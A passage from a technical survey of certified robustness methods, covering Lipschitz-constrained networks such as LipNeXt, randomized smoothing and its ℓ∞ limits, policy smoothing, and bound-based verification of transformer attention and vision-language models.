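### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

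A different approach limits how fast a network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin at an input is $m$ and the margin has Lipschitz constant $K$, the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\text{radius} = \frac{m}{K}$$

In the original small classifier, class A leads by 2.5 at (0, 0). The lead shrinks fastest where both ReLUs are active, because class B's score is then $2x_1$ and changes by up to 2 per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore 2.5/2 = 1.25 in ℓ2 distance. This is the largest possible radius, because the two classes tie at (1.25, 0).

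Once $K$ is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Finding a good value for $K$ is the hard part. The product of all the layers' constants is always a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. For example, suppose one linear layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, and the next halves $x_1$ and doubles $x_2$. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million.

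Layers with orthogonal matrices avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and any product of such matrices also has a constant of 1.

### LipNeXt

Orthogonal matrices are expensive to train, because an ordinary training step adds a small correction to the matrix and destroys its orthogonality. Most earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. The rotation is the exponential of a matrix $A$ whose transpose is $-A$. Since training steps are small, a few terms are usually enough:

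$$e^A \approx I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$$

The approximation errors add up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Image classifiers usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which takes weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of one channel (one layer of the image's values) preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel, possibly reversing its sign. The proof is for convolutions in which values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

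LipNeXt has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and orthogonal matrices do the rest of the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. Instead of ReLU, LipNeXt uses an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it never shortens a vector.

The largest model has two billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG-16. The results below are for ℓ2 distance. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

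| Data set | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with AI-generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
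| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A change of length 36/255 spread equally over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale, as does a change of length 1 spread equally over an image with 150,528 values. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the radii in the table. But the ℓ2 certificates allow a larger change to a single value than the ℓ∞ ones do. One therefore cannot rank LipNeXt against the MTL-IBP networks by their percentages.

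Among Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt is a clear advance at radius 1, where the earlier network in the comparison certified 14.2% of the ImageNet test images. The gain is smaller at radius 36/255, where the best earlier network certified 40.7% with the help of generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Increasing the network's size seems to help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped, but only up to 64.

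### Whether the accuracy cost is inherent

For some problems, a robust classifier must be less accurate than the best non-robust one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues construct such a problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). One feature of the input matches the label most of the time, say in 95% of cases, and many others are each shifted very slightly towards the correct label on average. A classifier that averages the many weak features is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each weak feature by twice that shift can make them all point, on average, to the wrong label. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the one strong feature and is right only 95% of the time.

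For photographs, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle at small radii, because a perturbation too small to change what a picture shows does not change its correct label. The approximation theorem for interval bounds implies that a network can be accurate and also have its robustness certified by interval bounds, though the theorem does not limit how large that network must be.

Experiments suggest that at least part of the lost accuracy comes from the training methods, and some of it was due to poor tuning. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy from 71.5% to 76.8% and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% just by searching for better settings. De Palma got a further improvement by training certified networks to imitate the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet, this raised standard accuracy from 41.3%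 to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%.

At 8/255, however, progress has almost stopped. With careful tuning, plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 52.6% standard and 35.1% certified accuracy, compared with 55.3% and 34.5% for MTL-IBP, from 2024. Such close results may mean that ReLU networks trained with interval bounds have reached a limit. That limit does not apply to every network, since SortNet, a 2022 architecture with a built-in Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ distance, certifies 40.4% of the images at this radius with a standard accuracy of 54.8%. At 2/255, SortNet does worse than the ReLU networks on both measures, so it has not removed the loss of accuracy either.

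## Randomized smoothing

The certificates described so far concern the network itself, and computing them requires its weights. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a new classifier built from the network. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent label. If $f$ is the network, the new classifier is

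$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = k\big) \qquad \text{with } \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, independently. The usual names are base classifier for $f$ and smoothed classifier for $g$.

The base classifier $f$ may have adversarial examples very close to $x$, but a small pocket of them hardly affects the vote because few noisy copies land in it. A slight change to the image moves each noisy copy only slightly, so the vote shares change gradually. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not $f$, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$. Because the method needs only the network's answers, it works for any architecture and size, including a network hosted on a remote server.

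### From privacy to robustness

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. A program that answers questions about a database is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any answer. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. They added noise to the image or to an early layer, and averaged each label's score over many noise draws. If two numbers γ and τ limit how much the output probabilities can change, label $k$ is safe when its average score $s_k$ satisfies

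$$s_k > e^{2\gamma} \max_{i \ne k} s_i + (1 + e^{\gamma})\,\tau$$

With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, for example, a runner-up score of 0.2 requires a winning score above 0.57. Lecuyer and colleagues called their system PixelDP and applied it to Inception, a large image classifier from Google. Earlier certified defences had been tested only on small networks.

Their guarantee was loose, since the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the formula could prove. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and every other label to at most a share $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier answers A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

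$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. With the same σ, $p_A$ = 0.6 and $p_B$ = 0.4, the radius is about 0.13.

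### The worst classifier is a half-space

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with the vote shares at $x$. Suppose there are two labels and an attacker moves the image from $x$ to $x + \delta$, so that the noisy copies centre on $x + \delta$. The worst base classifier gives label A its required share $p_A$ at $x$ but as little as possible at $x + \delta$.

Whether a point helps A depends on how much likelier it becomes when the centre moves. For a point $x + v$, the new probability density divided by the old one is

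$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot v}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to the points furthest back in that direction, where the ratio is lowest, and continues forward until their total probability under the noise centred at $x$ is $p_A$. Any other choice with the same total would swap some of these points for others that lose less probability when the centre moves. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The points labelled A form a half-space whose boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.

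Moving the centre towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$ shortens that distance by the same amount, so A's new share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A wins if its share of the vote exceeds one half, which is guaranteed when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example with $p_A = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the vote. With more than two labels, the same argument limits the runner-up's new share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The bounds on the two shares are equal at the radius $R$. No formula based only on $p_A$ and $p_B$ can certify a larger radius, because the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond $R$.

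The small two-input classifier from earlier shows how good the bound can be. At (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, label A gets 99.36% of the vote, which gives a certified radius of about 1.245. The original classifier's exact ℓ2 radius is 1.25. The two radii are close because the nearest boundary is a straight line and the noise rarely reaches the other boundaries.

### Sampling and abstention

For a real network, nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, so the program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent label. Then they draw 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that label appears, and compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. They set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, since no other label can have a larger share, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with the lower limit in place of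 $p_A$. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains. The second batch has to be fresh because the label may have won the first partly by luck.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower limit is about 0.989, which reduces the radius from 1.163 to about 1.145. The loss is larger when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all $n$ copies get label A, some other label could still have a small share that the sample missed. With an error rate of 0.001, the best lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed

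$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.001^{1/n}\right)$$

| Noisy copies | Largest radius the program can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

A classifier that always returns the same label is robust at every radius, but randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of the input can certify it only up to 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Using ten times as many copies would add about 0.5σ.

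The error rate applies to each certificate separately, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong. These errors come from unlucky noise draws, and choosing a smaller error rate makes them rarer with little drawback. The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, whereas a deployed system uses a finite sample. A separate prediction procedure handles this by abstaining when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule with an alteration just inside the certified radius, which may leave the top two labels nearly tied. The system then often abstains, even though the winner of the ideal vote has not changed.

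The guarantee can also fail if a system discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure and computes the radius from the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which the system keeps only copies below −1 (label 0) or above 1 (label 1). At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the proof bounds each label's share of all copies, and the fraction that passes the filter changes with the input. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives label 0 a share of 18.4% and label 1 a share of 13.6%, and the formula then gives exactly 0.1. The paper also reports label changes inside the incorrectly computed radii of a published image classifier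 with such a filter.

### ImageNet and denoising

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so its vote is often wrong or too close to certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images. Their ImageNet classifier certified 49% of 500 sampled test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no other kind of certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

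Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need for special training by cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. Such a model expects an image multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, plus noise of variance $1 - \alpha$, where α depends on the stage of the process. The program chooses the stage at which

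$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha} = \sigma^2$$

and multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, which now consists of the diffusion model and the classifier together.

Diffusion models normally generate a picture in many small steps, but here a single step was faster and worked better. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the original, and that each further step adds new noise, which can only destroy some of that information. They used a publicly available diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a publicly available classifier with 305 million.

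Their ImageNet comparison gives the following percentages of certified test images, with standard accuracies in brackets. Each method uses the best of several noise levels for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues | 16 (33) | – | – | – | – |
| Noisy training, Cohen and colleagues | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
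| Specially trained denoiser, 2020 | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | 6 (38) | – | – |
| Diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| Best other method at each radius | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

(For radius 2, the 2019 paper's own summary lists σ = 0.5. This must be a slip, because 100,000 copies cannot certify more than 1.9 at that noise level.)

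Diffusion denoising was clearly ahead at radii of 0.5 and 1, but slightly behind at 1.5 and 2, and ten points behind at 3. Its lead at small radii may be partly due to extra training data, which the other methods did not use. At radius 1, it certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, although LipNeXt's certificates have no error rate.

### Better noise in 2025

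A higher σ allows larger certified radii but makes more images unrecognisable. Choosing σ separately for each image could ease this trade-off, but it breaks the proof. The theorem compares votes only under the same noise, and an attacker's altered image might get a different σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level σ may vary between inputs as long as it stays constant within each certified region. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and a second to label the image with that σ. Certifying the first gives a radius within which an attacker cannot change σ, and the final radius is the smaller of this and the second classifier's certified radius. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error rate. On ImageNet, they report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier work of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of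 0.5, 1 and 1.5. (A relative gain of 10% would raise certified accuracy from 50% to 55%.) The additional classifier adds about 60% overhead at inference.

Other work addresses the denoiser's mistakes. If the diffusion model misjudges the noise, the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error, so the damage tends to grow with the noise level. The classifier then receives images unlike those in its training data, a problem called covariate shift. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that produces especially misleading cleaned images and train the classifier on them. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method requires retraining the classifier, a step that diffusion denoising had made unnecessary.

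The noise can also differ between pixels. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) generate a separate noise level for each pixel value, so that unimportant parts of a picture can receive more noise. The certified region becomes a stretched ball, longer in the directions with more noise. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. A stretched region can be much larger than a round one, but its guarantee against an attacker who can choose any direction still depends on the pixel value with the least noise.

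### The cost of a certificate

In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. The diffusion method processes 825 small CIFAR-10 images per second on a faster processor, so a certificate that uses 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images would take about two weeks on one processor. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time.

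*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many runs of the network with a single one. The method approximates most of the network near the image with a linear function, then uses this to calculate an approximate distribution over the label probabilities. It draws its samples from that distribution, which takes almost no time. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, the method ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

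This faster method provides less certainty than ordinary smoothing. The usual confidence limit is based on the network's actual predictions on noisy inputs, while the limit of Lin and colleagues is based on samples from the approximating distribution. Their limit therefore accounts for chance variation in the sampling but not for errors in the approximation. Lin and colleagues offer a separate theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. But their linear approximation is meant for small noise, and noise with σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet photograph has a typical length of 194, so the approximation could be poor there. Unlike ordinary smoothing, the method also needs access to the network's internal calculations.

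### What the radius means for each pixel

An ImageNet photograph usually enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or $d$ = 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by $t$ moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of $t\sqrt{d}$, which is about 388 times $t$. A certified radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change to all values only up to

$$\frac{1.16}{388} \approx 0.0030 \approx \frac{0.76}{255}$$

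This is less than one step on the usual colour scale. The same certificate allows a single value to change from 0 to 1.

The ℓ2 radius would have to be 12.2 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This requires noise with σ = 5.2 if the top class gets 99% of the votes, and σ = 3.2 even if all 100,000 noisy copies vote for it. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so little of the picture would remain visible under that much noise.

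Higher resolution does not necessarily weaken the guarantee for each pixel because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into one of 56 × 56 and reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so the larger image can start with four times the σ. Its certified ℓ2 radius is then four times as large, but so is $\sqrt{d}$, and the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat information from their neighbours.

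### The barrier for ℓ∞ distance

Cohen and colleagues expected that other kinds of noise would suit other measures of distance. They were right about ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise to certify 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. Researchers cannot add Gaussian noise to a word, so for text they delete or replace words at random. But three papers from February 2020 reported fundamental obstacles for ℓ∞ distance.

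The simplest argument is in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020). It covers noise that is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution in every coordinate. Consider a base classifier that adds up all $d$ coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which therefore varies by only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who raises every coordinate by $t$ raises the sum by $td$. The attack overcomes the noise once $t$ reaches roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, so no valid certificate based on vote shares can go much further. Kumar and colleagues make this precise for ℓ∞:

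$$t \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}} \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99 to 1, the limit is about 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so other noise of this kind could at best triple the guarantee. Uniform noise with the same σ does far worse and cannot certify even 0.003/255.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider any noise distribution, including those with dependent coordinates. To guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the coordinates. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost optimal.

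Yang and colleagues go further and let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily between inputs. They impose only a weak accuracy condition, that some base classifier can still, after smoothing, distinguish any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart. Even then, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

These theorems limit only certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares, and a particular smoothed network may be much more robust than the worst one. Suppose label A occupies a ball around an ImageNet photograph that contains 99% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The image has so many dimensions that nearly all noise vectors have a length close to 194, and moving the image by a distance $s$ increases the typical distance of a copy from the ball's centre only to about $\sqrt{194^2 + s^2}$. The majority vote does not change until $s$ reaches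 about 17.9, which is enough to cover a change of 11/255 to every pixel value. The standard certificate gives a radius of only 1.16 because it uses only the vote shares, which would be the same if label A occupied a half-space containing 99% of the copies.

One way around the barrier is to collect more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that does this, but it was about 100 times slower than the ordinary procedure. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also addresses the barrier through the certification step, with a theoretical analysis of how that step works. Redundancy between pixels is another possible remedy, since the noise variance that Blum and colleagues require grows only as fast as the variance that averaging can remove. At 8/255, however, the required noise is high from the start, and averaging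 noise with σ = 3.2 down to 56 × 56 pixels still leaves a standard deviation of 0.8.

### Smoothing a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward over a sequence of steps called an episode. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action from each observation. Certifying single actions is not enough, because one changed action can alter everything the agent observes afterwards. Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every observation and certifies the total reward over the episode.

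The attacker may alter every observation, but the squared ℓ2 lengths of all the alterations in an episode must add up to no more than $B^2$. If the agent reaches a certain total reward with probability $p$ without an attack, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the half-space bound applied to the noise of the whole episode. Khilji and colleagues prove a similar comparison for an attacker who reacts to what has happened so far, provided that the attacker chooses each shift before the next noise draw.

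Suppose an agent earns at least 100 points in 95% of episodes, with σ = 0.5 and $B$ = 0.5. Under any permitted attack, it still earns at least 100 points in at least 74% of episodes. If rewards are never negative, its expected total reward is therefore at least 74 points. The guarantee covers only the total reward, so an attack may still change many individual actions. The budget is also small, since an attacker who spreads it evenly over 1,000 steps can move each observation by an ℓ2 distance of only 0.016.

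## Certificates for language models

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, as the pixel values of a photograph can. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and even the smallest edit replaces one token with another. Someone must therefore decide which altered inputs should get the same answer before certifying robustness for text.

### What counts as a small change

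The most convenient region to certify is a ball around a word vector, the list of numbers into which the model first turns a token. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets the vector of one word move by up to ε and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Existing verifiers can handle this region because it has the same shape as those used for images. But the vectors of real words are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a small ball may contain no word except the original, and then the certificate covers only one actual sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. A ball large enough to reach a synonym can also contain words with a different meaning.

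Another option is to list the allowed substitutes for each word and require the same answer for every combination. All the covered inputs are real word sequences, but a fixed list ignores context. "Picture" can replace "film" in a review but not in "a film of oil". Lists also leave out added, deleted or reordered words. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 95 trillion for a 20-word sentence with five options per word.

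One can also generate paraphrases of a whole sentence, turn each into a single vector and enclose the vectors in a box. The paraphrases can differ in length and word order. The box misses any paraphrase whose vector lies outside it. It also contains points that no sentence produces, and possibly the vectors of sentences with a different meaning.

### Products inside attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each token collect information from others. Linear maps give every token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. A token with query $q$ assigns a score to each token $j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

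$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}} \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and the formula for the weights is called softmax. When the input varies, the query and the keys both vary, so each score is a sum of products of two changing numbers. Linear bound propagation needs a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound for each product.

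Suppose $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1. Two planes bound their product from above:

$$xy \le 1 + x - y \qquad\qquad xy \le 1 - x + y$$

At $(1, -1)$, where the product is −1, the left plane gives 3 and the right one gives −1. At $(-1, 1)$ it is the other way round. The standard method, from 2020, always uses the same plane. Taking the lower of the two everywhere would be more precise, but the result is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with a ReLU. If $A$ and $B$ are the two planes,

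$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$$

The known linear bounds for ReLUs then apply. A lower line of slope α turns the expression into $(1 - \alpha)A + \alpha B$, which is a valid upper bound for any α between 0 and 1. One version of the method sets α to 0 or 1 by a quick rule, and the other searches for good slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

They tested both on classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as with the 2020 method. With six layers, they were up to 1.8 times as large with the quick rule and up to 3.6 times as large with the search. But the search is slow. For six-layer classifiers of film reviews, it took 974 seconds on average to find the largest certifiable radius, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method.

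### Softmax

In softmax, raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 5, and each $e^{s_j}$ can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. No weight can exceed 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets an upper bound of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 5 = 3 on the weighted average. But the tokens with values 1 and 5 cannot both have a weight of 0.5. The true maximum is 2.75, which occurs when the token with value 5 has its highest score and the other two have their lowest.

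Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that this pattern is general. At the maximum, the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and all others have their lowest. After sorting $n$ tokens by value, a verifier therefore checks only the $n + 1$ possible dividing lines between the two groups, instead of all $2^n$ combinations of highest and lowest scores. No method that uses only the range of each score can give a tighter bound.

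The tests used small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, the exact softmax bound raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3% to 13%. The remaining looseness comes from other steps, such as treating the scores as independent when they all depend on the same image.

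### One attention head at a time

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the difficulty to the products rather than to softmax. He studies a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. Computing how far the head's output can move in a given direction is NP-hard, even with two tokens whose vectors vary within boxes. If the scores can move by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's range unless P = NP.

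The problem becomes easy when the query stays fixed. If $h_j$ is token $j$'s value in the chosen direction, the output can reach a level λ exactly when some allowed input satisfies

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately and then search for the highest possible λ. The same method gives exact answers when each word has a list of substitutes. Ten words with five options each form 9.8 million sentences, but the program evaluates only 225 terms per value of λ, because it checks five options for each of the other nine words with each of the five possible query words. This works for a head that takes the words directly as input. After the first layer, each token's vector already depends on several words, so the program can no longer maximise the terms separately.

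For queries that vary continuously, Ataei uses a semidefinite relaxation that tracks how the weights and values move together. He applied it to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on five short prompts. When every token's vector could move by 0.1% of its length, the gap between the bound and the worst case found by search was typically 0.9% of the output's range of movement. When the vectors could move by 2%, the gap was 21%. CROWN's linear bounds were looser on every head, but took at most 0.02 seconds.

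| Work | What it verifies | Altered input | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Image classifiers with one attention block | Pixels | 0.03–0.07 seconds on the smallest blocks |
| Liu and colleagues | Review classifiers with up to six layers | One word vector | 11–16 minutes for six layers, with the slope search |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | All token vectors | 22–382 seconds |

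Combining bounds on single attention heads does not give a useful certificate for GPT-2, because errors grow as they pass through the layers. Ataei predicts that linear bounds on the curved part of a calculation through one whole GPT-2 block are too high by a median factor of 140.

The largest of the six-layer review classifiers has roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 100,000 times as many. The review classifiers also only assign one of two labels, whereas a chatbot generates long answers in which each token depends on the ones before it.

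### safeNLP

The verification competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, does not require verifying a transformer. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses two collections of sentences. R-U-A-Robot concerns chatbots that have to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, and the other concerns medical chatbots that might give harmful advice. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units takes these as input and assigns the sentence to one of two classes, for example "the user is asking whether this is a machine".

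The competing tools analyse only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, on boxes around the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases. They do not analyse the language model that produced the vectors. If that model maps an unforeseen paraphrase to a vector outside the box, the certificate does not apply, although a program could easily detect this by comparing the vector's 30 numbers with the box's limits.

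The certificate also does not cover the chatbot's reply. An engineer could extend it to the reply by having the classifier trigger a fixed, truthful answer. The proof would then guarantee this answer for every sentence whose vector lies in a certified box.

### Smoothing a model that reads images

For full-size models, researchers have turned to statistical guarantees, which require only running the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that only observes answers may have to try every string in the worst case. This is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens.

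Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote among a fixed set of labels, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a checker, usually another language model, that sorts the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, leaves the text unchanged and takes the majority class. By the smoothing theorem, no change to the image within the certified ℓ2 radius can change that class, though the certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the majority is estimated from samples. The guarantee does not cover changes to the text.

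The checker can also make mistakes. If it errs with probability $e$ and labels a share $q$ of the answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

When $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below it, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can safely use $q$ without knowing $e$. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. Suppose 70% of the answers are harmful, and the checker labels 40% of those harmless but never labels a harmless answer harmful. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, so the majority verdict is wrong. The certificate still shows that the checker's verdict is stable, but not that the answers are harmless.

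Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and a language model must generate a complete answer for each copy. At one second per answer, 100,000 copies would take about 28 hours. Seferis and colleagues argue that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies reduces accuracy only slightly. However, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the largest certifiable radius by about a third.

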